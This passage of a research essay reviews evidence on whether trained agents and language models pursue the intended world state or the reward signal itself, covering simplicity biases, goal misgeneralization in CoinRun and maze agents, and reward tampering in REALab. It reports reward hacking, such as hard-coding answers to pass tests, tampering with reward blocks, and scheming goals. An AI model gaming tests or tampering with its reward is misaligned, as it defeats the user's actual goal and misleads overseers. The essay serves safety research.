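The most developed evidence starts with untrained networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function, so the probability P(f) that randomly chosen weights produce a function f depends on how many settings produce it.

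A general result in algorithmic information theory puts a ceiling on this probability:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

K̃(f) is a computable estimate of the description length of f, while a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. The result applies to maps that have a short description and send many inputs to the same output. The upper bound falls exponentially as functions become more complex.

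Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up again and again, though repeats would have been extremely rare if every function had been equally likely. All the frequent functions had low complexity on a measure related to file compression. From the distribution of these counts, they estimated that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude.

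The formula guarantees less than this experiment found, because it sets only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be improbable. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) adds that the rigorous proof covers only the true description length, which no program can compute, and only functions that are complex enough. The formula implies that any strong bias will be toward simplicity, but it doesn't explain why networks are biased at all.

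Training doesn't pick weights at random, so trained networks might not share the bias. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts, stopping each one when it classified every training example correctly. They compared how often the copies produced each labeling of a set of test examples with an estimate of how often random weights that fit the training data would produce it. The two probabilities agreed closely for several kinds of network, on images, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere. Changing the optimizer made little difference. To a first approximation, training behaved like Bayes' rule with P(f) as the prior.

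Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, deliberately weakened the bias toward simple functions. In some networks, a wider spread of initial weights makes the functions they compute before training more complex. The researchers trained such networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. With the usual spread, the networks typically learned functions simpler than the correct one. When the spread was eight times as wide, they learned overly complex functions and did much worse on simple targets.

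Even in the weakened networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This bias was still too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), the functions of complexity K have a combined probability proportional to 2^((1 − α)K). At α = 1, every level of complexity has the same total probability. At α = 0.9, the functions of 100 bits are together 512 times as probable as those of 10 bits.

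Similar networks trained on small sets of images also did worse as the initial spread grew. More recently, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues reported in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (2026) that networks with binary weights tend toward short descriptions. These findings don't mean that training prefers small networks. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the model that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest that could fit the data.

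### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose the seven-input network instead has to output a reward, where one input is 1 when a room is tidy and another is 1 when a camera reports that it is tidy. The two inputs always agree in training, so the network could learn to copy the first (the world-state hypothesis) or the second (the signal hypothesis). Random weights are drawn from the same distribution for every input, so these two functions are equally probable and the bias toward simple functions favors neither.

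The relative simplicity of the cues changes if the network has to compute one of them. Suppose the room counts as tidy when at least two of three objects are in place, and the network's input contains only the objects and the camera's report. Copying the report is then simpler than computing tidiness from the objects. If the input contains the objects but not the report, the network can't copy the report.

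This kind of simplicity therefore favors the explanation whose cue is closer to the network's inputs. For a robot that sees a room but never sees its reward, the closer cue is the room. When a language model can read the tests that will score its code, the tests may be a closer cue than what the user wanted.

The closest cue may also be one that nobody intended. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems usually depend on superficial features that are reliable only in the training context. It proposes using a small network to detect these shortcuts. If a small network can predict a robot's rewards from the color of the floor, a larger one trained on the same data may rely on it too.

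### Smooth functions first

Networks also tend to learn smooth patterns before jagged ones, which researchers call spectral bias. The theory is clearest for very wide networks. It splits the error into components, much as a sound splits into low and high tones, and under gradient descent with a squared-error loss each component shrinks at its own rate:

error in component k after time t = initial error × e^(−ηλₖt)

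Here η is the learning rate, and λₖ is large for smooth components and small for jagged ones. If λₖ is 1 for a smooth component and 0.01 for a jagged one, then when ηt reaches 5, the network has removed more than 99% of the error in the smooth component but only about 5% of the error in the jagged one.

Smoothness and short description often go together, but not always. A function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1 has a very short program, yet its output flips whenever a single input changes. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that P(f) also falls as a function becomes more sensitive to its inputs, so a short program doesn't guarantee that a network will find the function easily.

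In the magic-box case, spectral bias might favor the world-state hypothesis. Sliding a card in front of the camera changes little in a wide view of the room, but under the signal hypothesis the reward jumps to 1. A network that learns smooth functions would be slow to predict this jump, and without examples of tampering, nothing would train it to predict one. But if the network's input is the camera's own image, the reward changes with the image under the signal hypothesis, while under the world-state hypothesis identical images can have different rewards.

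### Small weights, flat minima and the learning coefficient

Training methods often penalize large weights, but gradient descent can favor small weights even without a penalty. Mingard and colleagues' 2020 paper cites a proof that for logistic regression, a simple classifier, gradient descent finds the solution with the largest margin. This solution needs the smallest weights to separate the examples by a given amount.

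A preference for small weights favors cues that the network already represents strongly. Suppose the network's internal activity is 2 for "tidy room" and 0.5 for "good camera report", and their weighted sum must equal 1. The smallest weights that achieve this are about 0.47 and 0.12, so the room contributes 94% of the output. If the strengths were reversed, the camera report would contribute 94%. If Turner is right that seeing a diamond activates a concept more strongly than reward does, this preference would favor relying on the diamond.

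Flatness is a related idea. A solution is flat if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce. Flat solutions occupy more of the space of possible weights. If one solution is twice as wide as another in each of 100 directions, it takes up 2^100 times the volume. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that Bayesian sampling finds each minimum with probability proportional to its evidence, which combines how well it fits the data with how much volume it occupies. Ordinary training would sample in nearly the same way if its random noise were constant and equal in all directions, which is a strong condition.

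Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers used specially chosen data to push a network's test error from a few percent to almost 100%, and a measure of flatness tracked the change closely. But the simplest measures of flatness can change even when the network's function does not. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second layer's by 10 leaves the function the same but raises the curvature of the loss with respect to the second layer's weights by a factor of 100.

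Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, avoids this problem with a quantity called the local learning coefficient, λ. (This λ has no connection to the λₖ above.) It measures how quickly the volume of nearby solutions shrinks as the tolerance for error gets tighter. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d directions, λ is d/2. Directions in which the loss doesn't change at all add nothing, and rescaling the layers leaves λ as it was. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner weighs a region of solutions by roughly e^(−F), where

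F ≈ nL + λ ln n

and L is the average loss per example. Suppose two solutions fit equally well and have λ = 50 and λ = 60. After a thousand examples the first leads by about 10^30 to 1, and after a million by about 10^60 to 1. Its lead grows even though both fit every example equally well, which can't happen when a learner compares two fixed hypotheses. The difference is that each region contains many slightly imperfect settings of the weights, and more data rules out a larger share of those around the more delicate solution.

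A small difference in fit can still overturn the result. If the second solution's loss is lower by 0.001 per example, it has an advantage of 1,000 in F over a million examples, compared with the first solution's advantage of only 138 from λ. Occasional errors in the reward signal could produce such a difference in favor of the signal hypothesis. If the signal is accurate, the comparison depends on whether λ is lower for a network that pursues the signal or for one that pursues the world state, and the theory doesn't imply either answer.

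### Limits on depth and computation

The description-length prior does not account for how long a program takes to run. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the description length, K + log₂ t, so taking a thousand times as many steps adds about 10 bits.

Networks face a stricter limit because information passes through each layer once. A network with 100 layers can carry out only about 100 steps in sequence before it produces an output, though a language model can take more by writing out its reasoning and reading it back. A reward-seeker must use some of its steps to work out what each task rewards, so this limit should favor direct goals on familiar tasks. The advantage shrinks for models that reason at length before answering, because they have more steps available.

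Unused reasoning may also fade, as Redwood Research suggested for schemers. Weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, could cause this. If it removes one part in 100,000 per step, a weight that does nothing useful loses 63% of its size in 100,000 steps. An agent that never gets a chance to tamper might therefore lose any specialized skill at tampering. But it would keep its general ability to plan, because the task also uses it, and that ability might be all the agent needs to tamper later.

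### Goals that point at existing concepts

A pretrained language model has concepts of honesty, reward and software tests before anyone rewards it. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asked how much simplicity could favor one goal over another in such a model. He was mainly concerned with schemers, but his analysis also covers AIs that seek reward.

Carlsmith complains that people use "simplicity" vaguely. It can mean the length of a program that does what the network does, or the number of parameters the network uses. He prefers the second meaning because parameters are a real constraint on training. An algorithm that uses fewer of them leaves more for other work, which could raise the reward. He also warns against using "simple" to mean "probable to begin with", which makes it true by definition that training favors simple goals. He suspects that the theoretical bound on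 P(f) has a similar defect, because for any probability distribution one can design a code that gives probable functions short names. He finds the experiments with compression measures more substantial.

He estimates the savings by assuming that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, so a goal that didn't need the concept could save no more than a millionth of the model. But if the AI needs the concept for its tasks anyway, as with Cohen's shared world model, the only savings are the parameters that would turn the concept into a goal.

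A goal can be pictured as a pointer to an entry in a list of concepts. If the model had 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), a 50-bit label could pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the goal with the simplest pointer would save at most about 50 parameters over one with a pointer of average length, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith uses this only as a rough guide and doubts that real networks have separate slots for goals.

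Complex concepts also may not be harder to point at. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but a model that has both concepts may be able to pursue either about as easily. If the concepts were listed from simplest to most complex, with pleasure at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355, their labels would take 4 and 17 bits, but that ordering is an assumption about how the network stores its concepts.

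Carlsmith points out that if training selected very strongly for simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up with that goal instead. He doubts this, and thinks that concepts that matter in training might be easier to turn into goals. That would favor both the intended task and the reward, since they are prominent in training. Overall, he expects schemers to have simpler goals than other models, but only by a very small margin.

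He also questions whether a bias toward simplicity should extend to goals. This bias helps networks predict the world because real patterns tend to be simple, but there is usually no true goal for a network to discover. The case for Occam's razor does apply to Cohen's model-based agent, because its explanation of reward is a prediction and some rule does produce the reward.

### Behavior that starts out more common

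If the cost of pointing is negligible, how often a model already acts on each concept may matter more. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines a policy with three options, two of which earn the same high reward. Under the average policy-gradient update, the two options, a and b, change relative to each other at the rate

d/dt ln(πₐ / π_b) = (πₐ − π_b)(R − R̄)

where πₐ and π_b are their probabilities, R is the reward for either, and R̄ is the policy's current average reward. The right side is positive if a starts out more common, so its lead keeps growing. Suppose a has a probability of 2%, b has 1%, and the remaining 97% of attempts fail and earn nothing. By the time failures have dropped to about 1%, a is roughly 50 times as common as b. Bayes' rule would have left the odds at 2 to 1.

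Geodesic, a research group, extends this to patterns of thought that produce the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of an aligned and a misaligned pattern looked identical during training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside it. In this model, an option's early lead is temporary when the other option earns more. For example, if honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always works, enough training leads to cheating.

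Large models can show a similar effect. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) starts from a language model that contains a mixture of policies, two of which, Alice and Bob, do well on different versions of the same underlying questions. Rewarding the model on Bob's version raised its accuracy there and lowered its accuracy on Alice's version to 0%, while the probability of the Bob policy rose to almost 1. Reinforcement learning amplified a policy that was already present, even though a policy that answered both versions correctly would arguably have been simpler. The mixture was artificial, so the result is better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does.

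In the comparison of kinds of simplicity below, "shown" means there is an experiment or proof in the setting named, "argued" means the case depends on further assumptions, and "conjectured" means the claim is a plausible guess.

| Kind of simplicity | Does training favor it? | Which explanation of reward does it favor? |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the whole function | Yes in small networks (shown); also in large pretrained models (conjectured) | The one whose cue is closer to the network's inputs, or neither if both are equally close (argued) |
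| Smoothness | Yes in very wide networks (shown) | World state, if tampering looks like a small change in the scene (conjectured) |
| Small weights | Yes in logistic regression (shown); more generally (argued) | The one whose cue the network represents more strongly (argued) |
| Flatness and a low learning coefficient | Yes for a Bayesian learner (shown); for ordinary training (argued) | Undetermined while the signal is accurate; the signal if errors make it fit better (argued) |
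| Few steps of computation | A fixed limit for each pass through the network (shown) | World state on familiar tasks (argued) |
| Reuse of what the model already has | Yes in an artificial mixture of policies (shown); more generally (argued) | The one that the model already acts on more often (argued) |

### When reward-seeking wins across many tasks

Reward-seeking may be rare at the start and still spread if it helps on many tasks. *Physics of RL* builds a model of this process. It defines a reward-seeker loosely as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, and then acts on that reasoning. It sorts every attempt at a task into reward-seeking or not, which gives an expected reward of

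R = ps + (1 − p)l

Here p is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking. The "reward-seeking skill", s, is the average reward of such attempts, and the "local skill", l, is the average reward of the others. All three lie between 0 and 1, and a hidden variable controls each of them through an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. If these variables, z for p, x for s and y for l, follow the gradient of expected reward, then in a single environment

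dz/dt = α_z p(1 − p)(s − l)

dx/dt = α_x p s(1 − s)

dy/dt = α_y (1 − p) l(1 − l)

The three α values, called learnabilities, set how fast each variable can change. Reward-seeking spreads only while s is greater than l, and each skill improves in proportion to how often the agent uses it. Either skill can eventually become perfect, so the outcome depends on how fast reward-seeking spreads compared with how fast local skill grows.

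In a single environment, the local skill usually catches up before a rare pattern becomes common. Suppose s is 0.6, l is 0.2, p is 0.001 and the learnabilities are equal. The local skill gets almost all the practice. By the time it reaches 0.6, reward-seeking has risen only from 0.1% to about 0.1002% and no longer has an advantage.

Diversity can change the result because learning transfers between environments. Suppose each environment adds half of its push toward reward-seeking to every other environment, while local skills don't transfer. Training on N environments then multiplies the effective α_z by 1 + 0.5(N − 1). If s stays near 0.6 while reward-seeking is rare, a rough calculation from the equations suggests that reward-seeking takes over at about 1,100 environments. If reward-seeking starts at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, that rises to about 11,000. A tenfold rarer pattern therefore needs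 about ten times as many environments, which is consistent with the nearly straight line that *Physics of RL* found in a log-log plot of the two.

The result also held in simulations where environments differed and transfer depended on how similar they were, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage in skill on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills did. The model leaves out penalties for long reasoning, and these could remove that advantage. If reward-seeking adds 300 words to each attempt and training deducts 0.0001 per word, it has to increase the task reward by at least 0.03 to offset the penalty.

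*Physics of RL* acknowledges that many of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that getting better at doing a task directly does not improve the reward-seeking way of doing it. A commenter wanted the model to include the difficulty of learning a skill. If a reward-seeker still needs all the local skills, it makes little sense to learn reward-seeking as well. The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

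That weakens the model as an argument for the signal hypothesis, because the same is true of "do what the user intends", a general goal that the model leaves out. If this goal and reward-seeking earned the same reward and transferred equally well, Geodesic's model suggests that training would favor whichever was more common at the start.

The definition of reward-seeking in *Physics of RL* is also broader than the signal hypothesis. According to the author's comments, it covers reasoning about what the grader wants, what will update the model's weights, or what number is in a particular memory location. He also says there that a reward-seeker could behave exactly as its designers intended. The paper's model predicts when reasoning about evaluation will spread, but not which part of the reward channel that reasoning will be about.

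### What a bit is worth

The theory leaves the effect of Carlsmith's 50-bit advantage very uncertain. The advantage means odds of about 10^15 to 1 under the description-length prior, but it is almost nothing if counted as 50 parameters out of a trillion. Mingard and colleagues found support for something like the description-length prior in small classifiers, but they measured the complexity of a network's complete set of answers. Changing which concept a goal points at might alter thousands of answers outside training and none within it, so the pointer's length may not indicate how much more complex the whole function becomes.

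Pretraining adds to the uncertainty because reinforcement learning starts from weights that are far from random. Mingard and colleagues (2025) say that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer introduces, beyond the initial bias toward simplicity. Experiments on large models haven't yet separated these influences. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found an average shift in behavior toward the grader's preferences of 86% in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flaws in scoring, compared with 33% in the original model. Any of the explanations above could account for that increase, including simplicity, transfer between tasks, or an existing habit.

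*Physics of RL* proposes experiments that could separate some of them. Researchers would fine-tune a language model so that reward-seeking reasoning gives it a known advantage on certain tasks, and set how often it reasons that way at the start. They would then train it on single environments and on increasingly large groups of environments, measuring how much each skill transfers. Adding a general habit of following the user's intentions, with the same starting frequency, would make the experiment a direct test of the two explanations.

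## What game-playing and maze-solving agents turned out to pursue

Turner's order-of-learning argument is most plausible for agents that learn a game from random weights. Researchers have trained hundreds of such agents on games where two features of the world always accompany success, then separated the features to see which one each agent pursues.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Goal misgeneralization means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The agent in the paper played CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end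 of the level, next to a wall. The rest of each level varied, so the agent couldn't just memorize a route.

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent still dodged enemies skillfully, but its behavior fit the goal "move right" better than "get the coin".

The raw success rate can hide this failure, because an agent running right often bumps into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with a baseline rate of 55.50%. The paper suggests that the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the small difference.

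Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent then went for coins wherever they were.

A maze-solving agent needed much more variety in training to stop relying on location. After always finding cheese in the top right corner, it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A Bayesian learner would drop the hypothesis "reward comes from the corner square" after a few mazes with the cheese on another square. The trained agent presumably kept going to the corner because doing so still brought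 it close to the cheese.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) confirmed that random variety isn't always enough, finding the same failure in gridworld agents trained on randomly generated levels. Methods that choose levels by regret, the gap between the reward an agent earned and the best it could have earned, were more robust. Suppose one level in a thousand separates the coin from the wall, and the coin is worth 1. Ignoring the coin there lowers the average reward by only 0.001 per level, but the regret on that level is 1, so a regret-based method would strongly favor that level for training.

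In these games, the agents came to pursue something in the world other than what the designers wanted, much as Soares predicted the diamond AI would.

### Inside the networks

The CoinRun agents used PPO, which trains an "actor" that chooses actions together with a "critic" that predicts future reward. The critic is the closest thing such an agent has to a hypothesis about its reward, so researchers have looked at which features its predictions depend on.

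In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined what influenced the critic using attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network's input raises or lowers an output. Coins, enemies and obstacles all appeared to influence it. The network also apparently mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step.

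Attribution alone is weak evidence. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argue in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that such maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the input or the game. Hilton and colleagues tested theirs by editing the network's weights to blind it to buzzsaws. The agent then lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while its losses from other causes barely changed. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edited network must have had another way of detecting them.

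Langosco and colleagues compared their own critic's predictions on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the predictions, but they were much higher at the end of the level. The two studies used slightly different versions of the game, and the false coin in the earlier one happened to be next to a wall, so it is hard to say how much the studies really disagree.

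Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it all 114 times, so the network predicted reward from one feature and acted on another. In Cohen's model-based agent, the explanation of reward determines the plan, but an actor-critic network can act on something other than its prediction of reward. Finding a belief about reward inside such a network therefore wouldn't establish that the agent acts on that belief.

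Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco's maze agents in more detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner supervised. In training, the cheese had always been within the 5×5 squares at the top right. They tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close, and they could predict its choice 82.4% of the time using three measures of distance. The agent had two goals instead of settling on one explanation of its success, and the layout of the maze affected which goal it pursued.

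About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids called channels. Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location. They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's preferred action at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in that maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behavior mainly, though not entirely, through the cheese's location.

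Setting a single number in one of these channels to a large positive value often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. The network had 32,768 such numbers at that stage. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also tracked the cheese.

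This is good evidence that a policy learner's representation of a world feature can steer its behavior, as Turner supposed. Mini and colleagues didn't look for a representation of reward, so their results don't show whether the network had one.

### Salience and order in 298 agents

The early experiments each tested a few kinds of goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object, such as a red cross, had a color and a shape. Some agents trained on one goal, and others then trained on a second. Brown and Young then gave every agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

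The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In the runs without distracting objects, Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favor in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to rank objects.

In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than color. An earlier test by Langosco and colleagues had the opposite result. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both studies used PPO and convolutional networks, so neither result supports a general rule about color and shape. Details of the drawings may matter. For example, black influenced choices least in Brown and Young's mazes, where the walls were also black.

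Their results on order bear directly on Turner's argument. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have. This resembles blocking, and Brown and Young based their mathematical model partly on the Rescorla-Wagner rule. If all features are equally noticeable, a stage of training in their model changes the learned values, w, approximately as follows:

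w_new = w_old + [(v* − φ·w_old) / |φ|²] φ

Here φ lists a 1 for each feature the goal has and a 0 for each feature it lacks, φ·w_old is the value the agent already gives that goal, and v* is the value at which training stops raising the goal's value. Suppose v* is 1, all feature values start at 0, and the agent trains on a red cross. Red and cross each get 0.5. If the agent next trains on a black cross, cross already provides 0.5 of the required 1, and training splits the other 0.5 equally between cross and black. Cross rises to 0.75 and black gets 0.25, half of what it would have got without the earlier stage. Red stays at 0.5, so the agent should prefer a red ring to a black one, even though it trained on black more recently.

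However, a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a relatively small part of the variation. This weakens the case for relying on early training to fix an agent's goal. They trained each agent from only one random start and used the same architecture for every agent.

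### Agents and reward models that can see a score

The CoinRun and maze agents saw images of their game but not the reward, which went only to the training algorithm. Their tests compared one visible feature with another, such as a coin with a wall. The results therefore show which feature of the world the agents pursued, but not whether they would pursue such a feature over a reward signal they could see.

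One of Langosco and colleagues' games displayed the keys the agent had collected in a corner of the screen, but didn't display its reward. The agent used keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It also occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys in the corner display, apparently treating them as ordinary objects in the game.

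*Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024) tested whether a displayed score affects behavior. Fifty trained agents had to hit one of two balls while the screen showed each of 861 combinations of their own score and their opponent's. The score influenced their choices in different ways. One group mostly hit the first ball until their own score approached 40 (the game ends at 41), then tended to switch. Another group's choice depended on whether the opponent had more than 10 points. These agents used the score as information about the state of the game, which isn't the same as trying to raise it.

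In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the reward in Atari games from the screen, so each network had to learn an explanation of the reward. In Seaquest, the score display was the most influential part of the screen, and removing it made the network's predictions much noisier. In Breakout, the network relied on the position of the ball, and removing the score changed nothing.

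The results differed because the two games update their scores at different times. Seaquest updates its score in the same frame as the reward, so the network only had to detect that some pixels had changed, without reading the digits. Breakout updates its score one step later, too late to help predict the reward, so it wasn't a fair test of which cue the network favors. When the score was useful, the network relied on it over other cues. This supports the idea that a network favors the cue closest to its inputs.

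The Seaquest result is the best evidence here for the signal hypothesis, but it is limited because these networks predicted reward and didn't choose actions. The on-screen score is also only a record of success, so painting a higher number there would make the network predict reward wrongly without earning any points in the game.

A wrong explanation of reward may not affect behavior. Michaud and colleagues trained another network on a gridworld where covering a goal block earned a reward of 1. The agent hid the block by standing on it, and the network learned to predict a reward whenever no goal block was visible. It therefore predicted a reward of about 1 in a world with no goal. Even so, agents trained on its predictions did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, including in a version with two goals. Michaud and colleagues note that the difference would matter if the world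 contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because an agent trained on the predictions would head for that object.

### Reward readings that an agent can alter

Some simulated worlds put the reward signal within the agent's reach. In *REALab* (2020), a simulation platform, feedback passes through physical blocks. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) explains that the distance between a pair of blocks encodes a number, such as the latest reward. Pushing one block corrupts the next reading, while pushing the other corrupts every reading from then on. In one task, small apples are worth 1 and large apples 10, but the agent has to stand on a sensor to open the door to a large one. It could also get a high reading by moving the blocks.

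*REALab* reports that agents could solve its tasks without being aware of the blocks or knowing they could move them. This caused difficulties in several experiments, so the researchers adjusted how hard tampering was by moving the blocks closer to or further from the objects that provided reward. The amount of tampering in such a test therefore depends partly on how often the agent bumps into the blocks, so it isn't a reliable measure of the agent's prior.

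Training also reinforces any tampering that raises the reward, as with Turner's button, so an agent that moves the blocks may simply have learned to do so. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar gridworld, where an agent can walk over tiles that change its reward function, and argues that an agent that maximizes observed reward may have an incentive to do this. Like Ring and Orseau's argument, this one assumes that the agent's goal is already the observed reward.

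### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

Evan Hubinger proposed a more direct test in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. Researchers would train an agent that sees its previous reward, as in meta-reinforcement learning, and then change the reward it sees. If the agent's goal was built into its network, it should keep pursuing the old reward or do badly on both the old and new rewards. If it had learned to pursue whatever the reward it sees favors, it should succeed at the new reward and fail at the old one. Hubinger would compare this agent with agents that never see a reward and agents that see the reward for each possible next action.

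An agent that switches to the new reward might be treating the reading as accurate evidence that the task has changed, so the switch wouldn't prove that the agent favors the signal hypothesis. A stricter test has to make the reading conflict with the task in a way the agent can detect.

Suppose an agent trains in mazes with several rooms. One room has a diamond on a plate and a lit lamp on the wall, and the agent gets a reward for each step it spends there. A sensor under the plate controls the lamp, and the reward program reads the lamp. After training, the researchers freeze the network's weights and offer the agent two rooms, one with a diamond and a dark lamp, the other with an empty plate and a lit lamp. Staying with the diamond would favor the world-state hypothesis, and staying with the lamp would favor the signal hypothesis.

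To test the effect of order, the researchers could give two groups of agents the same episodes in opposite orders. In half the episodes, a cover hides the lamp. If the covered episodes come first, Brown and Young's simplified formula gives the diamond a value of 1 and the lamp a value of 0. If they come last, the diamond and lamp each start with 0.5, and the diamond's value then rises to 1 while the lamp's stays at 0.5. A choice between a lit lamp and an empty room would reveal this difference, which wouldn't arise in a Bayesian learner. The researchers should also run the reverse experiment, with a cover over the diamond.

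Researchers could vary reliability by making the sensor fail on 1% of visits, so that the agent finds a diamond but gets no light and no reward. If both hypotheses allow for a 1% error rate, each failure shifts the odds by a factor of 99 toward the hypothesis that reward depends on the lamp. A thousand visits would include about ten failures, which together provide about 66 bits of evidence. For a Bayesian learner, that would cancel the penalty for having to locate a reward signal in the earlier example with a billion computers. A policy learner might hardly change, since going to the diamond would still earn reward 99% of the time. The maze agent that kept heading for the corner suggests this could happen.

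The test would need several controls. A second lamp, lit at random, would show whether agents pursue lights in general. Training some agents with only the diamond and others with only the lamp would show whether one is easier to learn. The Atari results suggest varying the delay between the lamp and the reward. To study tampering itself, the researchers could add a switch that turns on the lamp, but they would first have to let the agent learn about switches in unrewarded episodes, or it might ignore the switch only because it didn't know what switches do.

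An agent that chose the lamp might only have learned to like lamps, as other agents learned to like crosses. To rule this out, the researchers could use a different display in each training maze, such as a lamp, a number or a colored bar, and give the agent a memory so that it could work out which display showed its reward. They would also have to vary the object on the plate, or the diamond would be the only cue present every time. If the agent then chose an unfamiliar kind of display over an unfamiliar kind of object, it would have learned to pursue whatever display showed its reward, not just one familiar light.

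## What language models show about pursuing the reward signal

The agents in those mazes and games could learn what earned reward only by receiving it. A language model can also learn this from text, both in pretraining and in its tasks. For example, a coding task may include the tests that will score the answer. Researchers can therefore change what a model learns about its reward by giving it different text, without changing the task. This makes it much easier to set up a conflict between task and signal than in a maze with lamps. However, the model's training text may also have described experiments like this, and the model may recognize one.

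### Specification gaming and the signal itself

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts lists, and five tests determine the model's reward. The model could write a program that contains only the five expected answers. This is specification gaming, because the program doesn't sort anything but the tests still run as designed. The model could instead alter the code that computes its reward to always return the highest value. The term "reward hacking" has covered both behaviors since Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016. Turner argues in his later essay that the reward hacking seen in language models is almost all specification gaming, whereas his 2022 prediction was about systems that value the signal itself.

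The distinction is harder to draw for Cohen's argument. An agent that holds a card in front of the camera leaves the camera and the wire intact, much as a model that hard-codes answers leaves the tests intact. Cohen treats holding up the card as a natural result of believing the signal hypothesis. A model that hard-codes answers could likewise be acting on a belief that reward comes from passing the tests, or it could be repeating a trick that training reinforced, with no belief about reward. Either way, a model that knowingly hard-codes answers isn't pursuing what the user wanted on that task.

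### Four readings of a remark about reward

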